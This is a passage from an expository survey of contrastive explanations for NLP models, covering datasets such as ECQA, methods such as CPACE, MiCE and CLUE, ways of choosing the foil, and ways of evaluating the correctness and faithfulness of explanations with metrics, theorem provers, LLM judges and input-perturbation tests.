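The templates can't include a reason like "a frisbee can be on a roof after play". *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) introduced ECQA, a dataset that collects such reasons in explanations annotators wrote for 10,962 CommonsenseQA questions. The annotators saw the options and the correct answer, wrote separate statements supporting the answer and refuting each wrong option, and then combined the statements into a paragraph.

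One question is where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The correct answer is "air", and the wrong options are outside, park, roof and tree. The statement supporting "air" is that a frisbee is a disc designed for skimming through the air. The reasons against the other options are that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, and that it can be on a roof or in a tree after play. The only explanation for this question in CoS-E, an earlier dataset, was "A frisbee floats on air."

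The refutation of "outside" gives a reason why "air" fits the words "in play" better. It does not show that "outside" is false, since a frisbee in play usually is outside. Aggarwal and colleagues allow for this by requiring an explanation to show that the other options are incorrect or not best suited. Confusing these two requirements leads to mistakes, as in the question of what a cat can do, given that it can't talk. The wrong options include sleeping all day, shedding fur and seeing a king. The ECQA explanation begins "A cat can meow but cannot see the king", but a cat can see a king. The explanation could instead have given the relevant difference, which is that meowing is a way of communicating and seeing is not.

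Even people find it harder to refute wrong answers than to support correct ones. Three judges rated sets of ECQA statements as satisfactory, incomplete or worthless, and found 83.33% of the supporting sets satisfactory but only 66.67% of the refuting sets. A typical question has about two supporting statements and four refuting ones. Some tasks avoid this extra work. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) gives the example of QuaRTz, a dataset whose questions have two opposed options, so knowledge that supports one also bears on the other.

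ECQA's explanations also lack the brevity that Miller regards as an advantage of contrastive explanation. They average 49.5 words, against 6.8 for CoS-E, because they address every foil, whether or not the reader had it in mind. Since the annotators explained the dataset's answer rather than a model's, a system can learn from ECQA what a correct explanation looks like, but the dataset provides no evidence about whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning.

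### CPACE step by step

In *Distinguish Before Answer*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used ECQA to train CPACE, a successor to KACE for multiple-choice questions. CPACE generates an explanation first and gives it to the model that answers the question, whereas KACE explains a label that a classifier has already chosen.

Their worked example asks where you can find a magazine. The options are doctor, bookstore, market, train station and mortuary, and the answer is the bookstore.

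**Concept recognition.** A version of RoBERTa marks each word of the question and options as part of a concept or as background. If it finds more than three concepts in the question, the system keeps the three with the highest scores. Here the concepts are "magazine" and the five options.

**Knowledge retrieval.** For each option, CPACE looks for the shortest path in ConceptNet from the question's concept to the option. If there is no direct path, it chooses among other facts about the option by computing

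score = *w* × *N* / *N*ₖ,

where *w* is the fact's weight in ConceptNet, *N* is the number of facts about the option and *N*ₖ is the number that express a similar relation. The division by *N*ₖ favors unusual kinds of fact, which are more likely to set the option apart. CPACE also takes the first definition of each concept from a dictionary.

Chen and colleagues generate explanations by prompting a fine-tuned BART model. The input contains an instruction, the question, the options, the concepts and the retrieved knowledge. It ends with the beginning of a sentence, "Given concept sets [...], the difference among them is", which BART continues. They trained the model on ECQA and two other datasets. One of these, e-SNLI, has 549,369 training examples compared with ECQA's 9,741, but its examples are one-sided.

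Another model, ALBERT or DeBERTaV3, takes the question and the explanation as input and chooses an answer option. Because the input includes the question, the model can choose an option without using the explanation.

In the example, ConceptNet places magazines at the doctor, the bookstore, the market and the train station. On their own, these facts rule out only the mortuary. The generated explanation includes the statements "At market, magazines are not found" and that train stations have no printed works. Both are false and contradict the facts that CPACE had just retrieved. But the explanation leaves the bookstore as the only possibility, so a false refutation can help a system answer correctly.

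CPACE reached 87.4% on the CommonsenseQA test set, and five copies combined reached 89.8%, above human performance of 88.9%. This was a leading result at the time but is now mainly of historical interest, and the human ratings of the explanations matter more here. Five students rated 100 explanations, giving them 54.6 for being factual and 53.4 for distinguishing the options. The next table shows these ratings and ALBERT's accuracy on the development set, according to what the generator received in addition to the question and options.

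| Extra input to the generator | Accuracy (%) | Factual | Distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation generated | 73.8 | – | – |
| none | 78.3 | 47.0 | 26.0 |
| concepts | 79.1 | 48.2 | 28.2 |
| explanation prompt | 82.4 | 48.6 | 29.1 |
| retrieved knowledge | 83.5 | 52.2 | 50.1 |
| all three | 85.2 | 54.6 | 53.4 |

Accuracy did not rise in step with explanation quality. The prompt alone added 4.1 points to accuracy but only 1.6 to the factual rating and 3.1 to the distinguishing rating. The students rated explanations made with retrieved knowledge 21 points higher for distinguishing than those from the prompt, but ALBERT's accuracy was only 1.1 points higher with them. The simplest generator improved ALBERT's accuracy by 4.5 points even though about three quarters of its explanations failed to distinguish the options.

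If the ratings are shares of 100 explanations, between 8 and 53 of the best system's explanations were both factual and distinguishing. So accuracy can rise while about half of the explanations fail to be both, and a developer who measured only accuracy would not notice.

Part of the trouble may be that CPACE addresses all the options at once. If a rater accepts an explanation only when all five of its statements are true, and each statement independently has an 89% chance of being true, the rater would accept about 56% of explanations. A system that addressed only the foil the reader cared about would have fewer chances to make a mistake.

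Explanations written by people raised ALBERT's accuracy to 96.9%. Chen and colleagues see the gap as room for improvement, but some of it probably comes from label leakage. The ECQA paragraph about the frisbee concludes that it is "most likely to be in the air", which states the answer. ALBERT also reached 84.2% with the retrieved knowledge alone, so turning that knowledge into an explanation added only one percentage point. The gain was larger for DeBERTaV3, which rose from 85.1% to 87.9%.

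Newer evidence also suggests that an explanation's effect depends only partly on its quality. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, added explanations to the worked examples in a prompt and tested four language models on six datasets, including ECQA. The explanations often improved accuracy on the classification tasks. When the researchers swapped explanations between examples, so that each belonged to a different question, the models were partly robust to the mismatch. Choosing a model's most faithful self-explanations brought only small average gains, and the choice differed substantially between two measures of faithfulness.

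### The smallest edit that changes the answer

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents MiCE, a method that answers "Why not B?" by editing the input until the model predicts B, the foil. For a model *f* and an input *x*, this means finding an edited input *e*(*x*) such that *f*(*e*(*x*)) = B. The edit should be small and read naturally.

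In an example from Ross and colleagues, a model is given a letter to Ann and answers that she and her children will travel by train. The letter's writer promises to meet them at the train station. For the foil "on foot", MiCE edits the letter so that the writer promises to meet them "at your home on foot", and the model changes its answer to "on foot". The foil "by car" would require a different edit.

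In its first stage, MiCE trains T5 as an editor. It hides the words that most affect the model's score for a label, between 20% and 55% of the text, and trains the editor to restore them given the label. In the second stage, it hides words in a new text and gives the editor the foil instead. The editor generates 15 replacements at a time. MiCE searches for the smallest share of words, up to 55%, that it can hide and still get a replacement that changes the model's answer. It keeps the three most promising versions and makes up to three rounds of edits.

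On RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about reading passages, MiCE found an edit that produced the foil for up to 94.5% of questions. But the edits were not very small, changing about a third of the words on average, compared with about 17% for film reviews with two possible labels. Hiding words at random instead lowered the success rate to about 80% and raised the share of changed words to 44%.

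Unlike CPACE's sentences, every successful MiCE edit demonstrates a fact about the model, because MiCE has checked that the edit changes the answer. But the changed words were not necessarily the reason for the original answer. The edit to Ann's letter removes "train station" and adds "on foot", and either change alone might be enough. Testing this would require removing "train station" without adding "on foot". The edit also changes the writer's small town to a small house, which has no obvious bearing on the journey. MiCE does not state a reason for the answer, so the reader has to work it out from the changed text.

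A language model can also propose such an edit for its own answer, as a counterfactual self-explanation, but the model has to be run on the edited input to find out whether the answer changes. MiCE needs access to the model's gradients to decide which words to mask, so it cannot explain a model available only through a chat interface.

### Where a foil can come from

CPACE explains the differences among options that it receives as input, so it cannot be applied directly to open questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that a system could first generate several possible answers and then compare them. This would require a way to choose which alternative to use.

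Ross and colleagues used the model's second most probable answer as the foil. This is a sensible choice for a developer who wants to know what the model nearly answered. A suitable foil is harder to identify for open questions. If a model answers "in the cupboard", its second most probable answer may be "in the cabinet", which leaves no contrast to explain. The system first has to group answers that mean the same thing.

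The usual calculation can also fail when the answer is far likelier than the foil. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, met this problem in speech translation. When an English speaker says "I am curious", an Italian translation has to use either the feminine *curiosa* or the masculine *curioso*. The researchers wanted to know which parts of the audio led a model to one form rather than the other. Write *p* for a probability before removing part of the audio and *q* for the probability afterwards. A common score is

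[*p*(answer) − *q*(answer)] − [*p*(foil) − *q*(foil)].

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 and the foil 0.01, and removing part of the audio halves both. The answer is still 90 times as likely as the foil, so that part had no effect on the choice between them. Yet subtracting the foil's drop in probability from the answer's gives a score of 0.45 − 0.005 = 0.445, which looks like strong evidence for the contrast. Conti and colleagues used the relative score that Jacovi and colleagues had applied to classifiers. It compares the answer's share of the two probabilities' sum before and after the removal. Here that share is 0.989 both times, so the score is correctly zero.

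For translation into French, maps of the audio made with the common score correlated at 0.93 with maps made without a foil, while those made with the relative score correlated at only 0.33.

The model that Conti and colleagues tested could also produce outputs that were neither the answer nor the foil, which a model with a fixed list of options cannot do. They therefore reported coverage, the share of outputs that still contained one of the two words, separately from how often the model switched between them. When they removed the 2% of the input that the common score ranked highest, coverage fell below 20%. With the relative score, it stayed above 30% even after they removed 20%. Among the covered cases, removing the top 5% changed over 70% of feminine forms to masculine, but the reverse change levelled off at about 30%, perhaps because the model defaults to masculine forms. Tests of contrastive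 explanations for open questions also need both coverage and the switch rate, since a model given an altered question may produce neither the answer nor the foil.

*COFFEQA* (2026) describes a way to make training examples for questions about a passage. A language model classifies the answer as a person, place, organization, date or number and proposes another answer of the same type. It then edits the passage as little as possible to support the new answer. The resulting foil always fits the question grammatically, but it may be one that neither the user nor the model would have considered. The edit may also explain little. For example, if the passage says that a treaty was signed in Vienna, replacing "Vienna" with "Geneva" throughout shows only that the answer depends on the passage naming Vienna.

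*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on represented beliefs, desires and intentions, recommends matching the foil to what the user expected, for instance by letting the user name it. The contrastive explanations in the study were significantly shorter than full ones, and their median length did not grow as the full explanations got longer. Using the foil the user expected is probably the safest choice when the explanation is for a user. The user can ask "Why not the dishwasher?" in a few words, and the answer then addresses that question even if the model's second choice was "shelf".

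Users often leave the foil out, so a system may have to guess it from the question's wording and context. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who reportedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks at all.

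To find out how people choose a foil, the researchers wrote five short scenes in three versions each. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room, and someone asks why. About 50 people chose which of three alternatives, such as Sally turning on the air conditioning, the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about 50 saw the same scenes. One chose what could happen next, one chose which alternative was closest to what happened, and one chose what could have happened instead.

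The chosen foils correlated most strongly with the alternatives that people thought could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and what people expected beforehand (0.58). Besch and Gerstenberg infer that the event itself changes which alternatives seem relevant. Learning that Sally opened the window suggests that she wanted cooler air, which brings the air conditioning to mind.

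They gave the same task to four language models, sampling 50 one-letter answers per scene. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent answer matched the foil most people chose in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Guessing among three alternatives would match in about 5 scenes.

The researchers also used cross-entropy, which is lower when two distributions are more alike, to compare the full distribution of choices and not only the favorite. Predicting one half of the human participants from the other half gave a score of 0.86, while the models scored between 1.65 (Llama) and 2.63 (Qwen). Spreading the choices evenly over the three foils would have scored ln 3 ≈ 1.10, better than any of the models. The models probably scored so poorly because they gave nearly the same answer every time, even for scenes where people disagreed.

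The experiment used only 15 scenes and did not let the models reason before answering, and stronger models have since appeared. It also supplied the candidate foils, so it did not test whether a model can generate the right one. Still, a system that silently picks one foil will sometimes answer a question the user did not ask. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that users of chatbots may need to state the foil. A system could also state its assumed foil in the explanation, so that the user can correct it.

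### Explaining why a model is undecided

When two sources disagree, a contrastive explanation can draw its alternative from the evidence. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren et al., 2025) presents CLUE, which explains why a model is unsure about a claim. The model takes the claim and two pieces of evidence, and classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral.

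CLUE first measures the uncertainty as the entropy of the three probabilities:

*u* = −Σ P(label) log P(label).

*u* is about 0.39 when the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. It rises to about 0.86, close to the maximum of 1.10, when they are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05.

CLUE then looks for pairs of phrases that the model connects strongly. It measures these connections by attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different words, taken from the attention component that matters most to the answer. An algorithm groups strongly connected words into phrases, and another language model labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE keeps the three highest-scoring pairs. In one version, it includes them in a prompt for the model to give its verdict and then explain how the agreements and conflicts affect its confidence. In another, it also reduces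 the model's attention to all other words while the model writes.

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues adapted an earlier method that alters the input. They insert a random adjective or adverb and record two things: how much the uncertainty changes, Δ*u* = |*u*(before) − *u*(after)|, and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. If the explanations are faithful, they should mention the words that changed the uncertainty most. The measure, called Entropy-CCT, is the correlation between the two:

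*r* = [(mean Δ*u* if mentioned − mean Δ*u* if not) / standard deviation of Δ*u*] × √(*s*(1 − *s*)),

where *s* is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. A value of zero means that mentioning a word is unrelated to its effect.

Across three models and two datasets, a plain prompt asking the model to point out conflicting or supporting phrases scored between −0.028 and −0.130, meaning its explanations tended to mention the words that mattered less. CLUE scored 0.005 to 0.089 with the prompt alone and 0.020 to 0.102 with adjusted attention. The improvement was consistent, but the correlations are small, and the largest accounts for about 1% of the variation in Δ*u*.

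Entropy-CCT also does not take into account which answer is most probable. If an inserted word changes the probabilities from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, the model's answer changes but the entropy does not, so Δ*u* is zero. The measure is therefore reasonable for explanations of uncertainty but unsuitable for explanations of why the answer was A and not B.

Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the plain prompt and one from each version of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 67.8% of the time and for helpfulness 73% of the time. Because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, random ranking would put one of them first 67% of the time. These figures therefore show no sign of a preference for CLUE in overall quality and a modest one in helpfulness, although Sun and colleagues report a consistent preference.

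Sun and colleagues suggest using CLUE for question answering when sources conflict. The answer that the other source supports would be a natural foil, and the conflicting phrases would supply the reason. CLUE would not help when the model's uncertainty comes from something else, such as missing evidence or a gap in its knowledge.

### Asking a language model for the contrast

The simplest way to get a contrastive explanation from a current language model is to ask for one. *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners* (Yao, 2024) added the sentence "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer" to a prompt, so that the model in effect generates its own foil, the wrong answer. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 88.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 41.3% to 62.2% on the algebra questions of AQUA-RAT. These gains are relative to a standard prompt, so they may come partly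 from the model writing more before it answers. However, Yao reports that the method also beat step-by-step prompting on most of the arithmetic and commonsense tasks.

Asking a model why it rejected an alternative does not necessarily improve its answers. In a pilot study by Rastogi, three open models answered 40 questions by choosing among short profiles. They gave a reason for rejecting a particular candidate in 20.8% of cases when not asked for one and in 72.5% when asked, but their accuracy was nearly the same (68.4% and 68.2%, respectively). Any benefit from the additional explanations in this study would therefore have to come from what they tell the reader.

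Rastogi found incorrect reasons about as often when the model had volunteered a reason (31.6%) as when it gave one on request (31.8%). In 18.8% of the items Rastogi attempted, the model gave a reason for rejecting the correct answer.

These were small models, but the weakness also appears outside that study. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), a review of multiple-choice testing, cites evidence that language models struggle to reason about why wrong options are wrong, even though people have rated the models' explanations above those of crowd workers. It proposes test questions that require the model to explain its choice, so that picking the correct letter is not enough for full credit.

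## Checking whether an explanation is correct

A single rating for a whole explanation does not show where the explanation went wrong. One of its claims may be false, or all of them may be true without supporting the answer. It may also support the answer without giving any reason against the foil. A correctness check can look for these faults separately:

1. Split the explanation into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
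2. Check whether each claim is true, using the question or an outside source.
3. Check whether the claims, together with the question, support the answer.
4. If the explanation is contrastive, check whether the claims also give a reason against the foil.

The plates explanation, "Clean, dry plates are stored in a cupboard; a dishwasher is for dirty ones", makes two claims, and both are true. The first supports "cupboard" because Sam's plates are clean and dry, and the second counts against "dishwasher" because they are not dirty.

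Other second clauses would fail one of the checks:

| Second clause | True? | Reason against "dishwasher"? |
|---|---|---|
| a dishwasher is for dirty ones | yes | yes |
| a dishwasher runs on electricity | yes | no |
| a dishwasher only holds cutlery | no | it would be, if true |

The clause about electricity has no bearing on the choice, whether the plates are clean or dirty. This is easy to miss because the clause is true and mentions the foil. The clause "a dishwasher is for dirty ones" does tie the choice to a fact in the question, because it would favor the dishwasher if the plates were dirty. CPACE's raters likewise scored truth and the power to distinguish options separately.

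An explanation can easily pass the fourth check by accident, because the plates can only go in one place, so any proof of "cupboard" also rules out "dishwasher". This is the exclusion model that Lipton rejected, and it would make every sound one-sided explanation count as contrastive. A checker should therefore set the first claim aside and ask whether the second still counts against the dishwasher.

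### Word overlap with a reference text

The cheapest automatic method compares an explanation with a reference explanation written by a person. Two common scores are BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, which they developed for summaries. Write *p*ₙ for the share of the explanation's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Then

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4),

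where *b* lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference. ROUGE-*n* works in the other direction and gives the share of the reference's *n*-word sequences that occur in the explanation.

Take the plates explanation as the reference and compare two others with it:

- Wrong: "Clean, dry plates are stored in a dishwasher; a cupboard is for dirty ones."
- Right: "Sam's washed plates belong in a cupboard, and only unwashed plates need a dishwasher."

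All three texts have 14 words, so *b* is 1.

| | Wrong explanation | Right explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 14 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Two-word sequences | 11 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Three-word sequences | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Four-word sequences | 5 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| BLEU | 0.69 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The wrong explanation gets a much higher BLEU score than the right one because it only swaps two nouns in the reference explanation, while the right one uses different words. Researchers usually pool the BLEU counts over a whole test set, which makes scores of zero rare, but swapping two nouns or leaving out a "not" still lowers the score only slightly.

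Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, compared such scores with human ratings. Crowd workers rated explanations from seven systems, along with the original e-SNLI explanations, for 100 sentence pairs. The systems' BLEU scores ranged from 18.84 to 29.01 out of 100, but the ratings of the highest- and lowest-scoring systems did not differ significantly for correctness of the explanation, correctness of the label, grammar or use of common sense. The same two systems were also furthest apart on BLEURT, a metric trained to predict human judgments.

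A difference that is not significant could still be real, and BLEU may still be related to quality. Raters did distinguish an ensemble with a BLEU score of 27.09 from two systems that scored just under 20. But a ten-point gap in BLEU did not guarantee that people would notice a difference.

The human-written references were also a problem. They ranked in the lower half on all four ratings, so a system could lose points by improving on them. Each reference also gives only some of the possible reasons. In one pair, the premise describes a man playing the accordion while happy people pass by, and the hypothesis describes him performing a mime act while angry people glare. Several systems explained that he could not do both at once, while another wrote, "Happy people are not angry people." Word overlap is higher for whichever explanation is worded more like the reference, and it does not measure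 whether either reason is correct.

### How many human explanations are valid arguments

A logical check needs no reference text. When Valentino and colleagues translated explanations into logic by hand, they used two sets of science questions, WorldTree and QASC, as well as e-SNLI. Explanations in WorldTree average six sentences, and those in QASC have two. The annotators sorted the explanations into five classes, shown here as percentages:

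| | e-SNLI | WorldTree | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with every sentence needed | 31.37 | 12.24 | 17.65 |
| Valid, with redundant sentences | 31.37 | 26.53 | 7.84 |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would repair it | 17.65 | 38.78 | 21.57 |
| Logical error | 9.80 | 6.12 | 17.65 |
| No recognizable argument | 9.80 | 16.33 | 35.29 |

On average, 42% of the explanations were valid. Most e-SNLI explanations were valid, but half of the valid ones contained something redundant, often because they simply repeated the hypothesis.

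These figures are rough. Valentino and colleagues describe samples of 100 per dataset, but the percentages are all multiples of 1/49 or 1/51, which suggests that each was calculated from about 50 explanations. When two annotators labelled the same explanation, they chose the same class 72% of the time.

The sentences in an explanation can be true and still fail to support the answer. In one QASC explanation, the reason given for chordates belonging to the vertebrates is that both have a closed circulatory system. Earthworms also have a closed circulatory system, but they are not vertebrates.

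Other gaps are more forgivable. A WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation says that the environment affects acquired characteristics and that seed type is inherited. This supports the answer only if the environment affects no other characteristics, which most readers would assume. The plates explanation relies on a similar assumption, that dishwashers are only for dirty plates. Accepting explanations that lack only a plausible premise raises the average share of acceptable explanations from 42% to 68%, so an evaluation should report these explanations separately.

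Valentino and colleagues also checked whether the explanations in the two sets of multiple-choice questions were contrastive. They counted an explanation as non-contrastive if the question had more than one plausible answer and the explanation gave no reason to prefer the correct one. This applied to 26.53% of the explanations in WorldTree and 49.02% of those in QASC. The rest did not necessarily give a reason against any option, because the definition excludes questions with only one plausible answer.

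A word-overlap score that used these explanations as references would reward a system for reproducing their invalid arguments.

### Theorem provers

Translating explanations into logic by hand takes expert time. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) used a language model for the translation and Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, for the proof. Each sentence of the explanation becomes an axiom, the premise becomes an assumption, and the hypothesis becomes the statement to prove. For a multiple-choice question, the question and its correct answer form the hypothesis.

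In one example, a smiling woman is playing the violin, and the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument. The explanation "A violin is an instrument" becomes

∀*x* (Violin(*x*) → Instrument(*x*)),

and the hypothesis follows. If a proof fails, the language model receives the failed step and rewrites the explanation, for up to ten rounds.

With GPT-4, the share of explanations that passed rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, 12% to 55% on QASC and 2% to 37% on WorldTree. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) added a grammatical analysis before the translation and several checks after it. With DeepSeek-V3, the share that passed under the improved system rose from 41% to 95% on e-SNLI, 17% to 90% on QASC and 7% to 73% on WorldTree.

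The starting figures probably understate how many explanations were valid. Valentino's annotators accepted 63% of their e-SNLI sample, whereas the first system initially accepted 36% of a similar one. A bad translation can make a proof fail even when the explanation is valid, and Quan and colleagues found that syntax errors often caused the low starting rates. When they used GPT-4 for the translation step in place of Llama2-70b, a weaker model, the share of Llama2-70b's e-SNLI explanations that were successfully refined rose from 7% to 65%.

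Later papers address these problems separately. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) tests the translation alone by having the model leave the proof blank. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) notes that a prover can return different verdicts on the same input, and takes a majority vote over several runs.

A successful proof can also be misleading, because the prover treats the axioms as true. It would accept "a dishwasher only holds cutlery" as an axiom. People who checked the rewritten explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found no false ones for e-SNLI or WorldTree, but about 2% of those for QASC contained a false sentence. One was "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is false of snakes. Some WorldTree explanations passed merely by restating the premise and hypothesis.

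Axioms can also contradict each other, which would let the prover derive any conclusion. The 2025 system checks for contradictions by trying to prove a statement that is false by definition. It also uses a language model to judge whether each "all" or "some" in the translation fits the real world, which the prover cannot determine. Without this step, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate rose slightly, from 95% to 96% on e-SNLI and from 90% to 93% on QASC, but human checkers found that wrong quantifiers became more common, affecting 16% of the sampled e-SNLI translations and 35% of the sampled QASC translations.

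Checking a contrastive explanation requires a second proof. The plates explanation, with one unstated premise added, can be written as:

1. Clean(*x*) → Cupboard(*x*)
2. Dishwasher(*x*) → Dirty(*x*)
3. Clean(*x*) → not Dirty(*x*)

Here *x* is a plate, and Cupboard(*x*) means that it goes in the cupboard. Sam's plates are clean, so the first axiom proves "cupboard". The other two axioms prove "not dishwasher" without the first. But "a dishwasher is for dirty ones" could also be translated as Dirty(*x*) → Dishwasher(*x*), and then the proof of "not dishwasher" would fail.

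Both versions of Quan's system prove only the correct answer and delete any sentence the proof does not use. In this example, they would delete the clause about the dishwasher, and the explanation would no longer be contrastive. One could avoid this by giving the prover "not dishwasher" as a separate goal, with the first axiom removed.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can rate an explanation without a reference text or a formal translation. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compared three such judges with people in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, a study of quantization, which makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely. Forty-eight people rated explanations for e-SNLI pairs from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence. The explanations came from three models in four versions each, so every correlation between judges and people is calculated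 from 12 averages.

None of these correlations was significant. The highest were 0.507 for trustworthiness, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, and 0.498 for coherence, with GPT-OSS-120B. With 12 data points, the 95% interval around 0.507 runs from about −0.09 to 0.84, so DeepSeek-R1 could be anywhere from useless to good as a judge of trustworthiness.

Even the correlation of 0.507 depends on a single model version, which both the people and DeepSeek-R1 rated lowest. Without that version, the correlation recalculated from the published averages is −0.25. DeepSeek-R1 barely distinguished between the other 11 versions, scoring them between 4.73 and 5.00, while people scored them between 2.92 and 3.51.

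Using several judges might not solve the problem. The trustworthiness scores from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a correlation of 0.862, well above the correlation between either model's scores and people's. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges may rely on the same surface features, such as fluency and length, when differences in quality are small.

The ratings also measure plausibility more than correctness. A judge that reproduced the ratings perfectly would still approve a false claim that people found convincing. Asking the judge about one claim at a time would at least make clear what it should check.

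### Testing an explanation by its effect

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, gave their judge a narrower task. They asked 13 language models to explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true. For example, Cassie might hate coffee and still buy it every day because she has to fetch it for her coworkers. Write *p* for the first statement, *h* for the second and *e* for the explanation. The explanation succeeds if the judge decides that

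- *p* and *e* together entail *h*, and
- *e* does not contradict *p*.

The judge only has to assign the usual natural language inference labels, so it needs no special scale for explanations. The second condition also stops a model from passing by repeating *h*, because *h* contradicts *p*. Success rates ranged from 11.28% for the smallest model without reasoning to 62.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning.

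Chan and colleagues also tested the judge, Gemma 4 31B, on explanations written to sound relevant without resolving the contradiction. It wrongly accepted 2% of those written by a language model and 6% of those written by hand. Success rates stayed similar when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Gemma as the judge.

The judge agreed with people less closely than its 82.3% agreement rate suggests. That rate covers the 79 explanations on which two annotators gave the same verdict. The reported precision and recall imply that the annotators accepted 17 of these and the judge accepted 21, with only 12 in common. A judge that rejected everything would have matched the annotators 78.5% of the time. The task was hard for people too, as the annotators agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.427).

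The test does not check whether the explanation is true. That is acceptable when the task is to imagine a possible reason for Cassie's behavior, but not when a model's explanation makes a factual claim about where plates go. Copying would also be a problem again in question answering. "Sam puts the plates in the cupboard" entails the answer and contradicts nothing in the question, but gives no reason. Anyone adapting the test would need to remove sentences that state the answer and check whether the remaining claims are true.

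Another approach is to look for signs of error in the words an explanation mentions. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 classify news articles, film reviews and short descriptions of things such as companies and albums, and explain each label. Patil also trained simple linear classifiers, which give each word a weight for or against a label. In the main analysis, Patil took the five strongest words on each side in a text and counted how many the explanation mentioned.

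With one of these classifiers, explanations of correct answers about news articles mentioned 15.4% of the contrary words on average, compared with 24.7% for wrong answers. The difference was similar for film reviews (13.0% against 19.8%) and for short descriptions. The contrary words probably misled DeepSeek-R1. Patil measured its accuracy on news as 87.7% after removing them from the articles, but 85.4% after removing random words instead.

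The result is less surprising given how the contrary words were chosen. Patil generally describes them as evidence against the predicted label, but in the detailed procedure that label comes from the linear classifier, not DeepSeek-R1. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels a review negative and the classifier correctly labels it positive. "Boring" then counts as a contrary word, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer. An explanation that mentions it may simply justify a wrong answer consistently. In such cases, comparing the two labels would reveal the disagreement without the explanation.

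Counting matching words could also penalize good contrastive explanations. Mentioning that a reviewer found the opening slow but praised everything after it may help explain why the review is positive rather than negative. Word matching cannot distinguish this explanation from one that treats the slow opening as decisive, just as it cannot distinguish "boring" from "not boring". A high count might justify having a person read the explanation more closely, but it does not show that the explanation is wrong.

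## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Even a correct explanation may be unfaithful. Nobody can work out a large model's reasons from its weights, so most tests of faithfulness change the input and compare the effect on the answer with what the explanation mentions. If a model answered "cupboard" because Sam's plates are clean, its answer should change if the plates are made dirty but not if they are made blue.

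### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, proposed a counterfactual test with three steps:

1. Insert a word or short phrase into the input.
2. Run the model again and see whether its answer changes.
3. If it does, check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted text. If it does not, count the explanation as unfaithful.

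The test judges the explanation for the altered input because the inserted word is known to have affected that answer. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", which makes sense because the man's suit is black. But the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

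Suppose a model gives the results below for Sam's plates. Without an insertion, it gives "cupboard" a probability of 0.90 and "dishwasher" 0.08. The probability of "oven" is 0.02 with or without an insertion.

| Insertion | Probability of "cupboard" | Answer | New explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the *old* plates | 0.88 | cupboard | Clean, dry plates are stored in a cupboard. | no verdict |
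| *carelessly* washed | 0.52 | cupboard | Clean, dry plates are stored in a cupboard. | no verdict |
| the *greasy* plates | 0.15 | dishwasher | Greasy plates need a dishwasher. | pass |
| the *blue* plates | 0.30 | dishwasher | A dishwasher is for dirty plates. | fail |

The explanation for the blue plates is true, but it fails the faithfulness test. "Blue plates go in a dishwasher" would have passed because it gives the reason the answer changed, even though that reason is a bad one.

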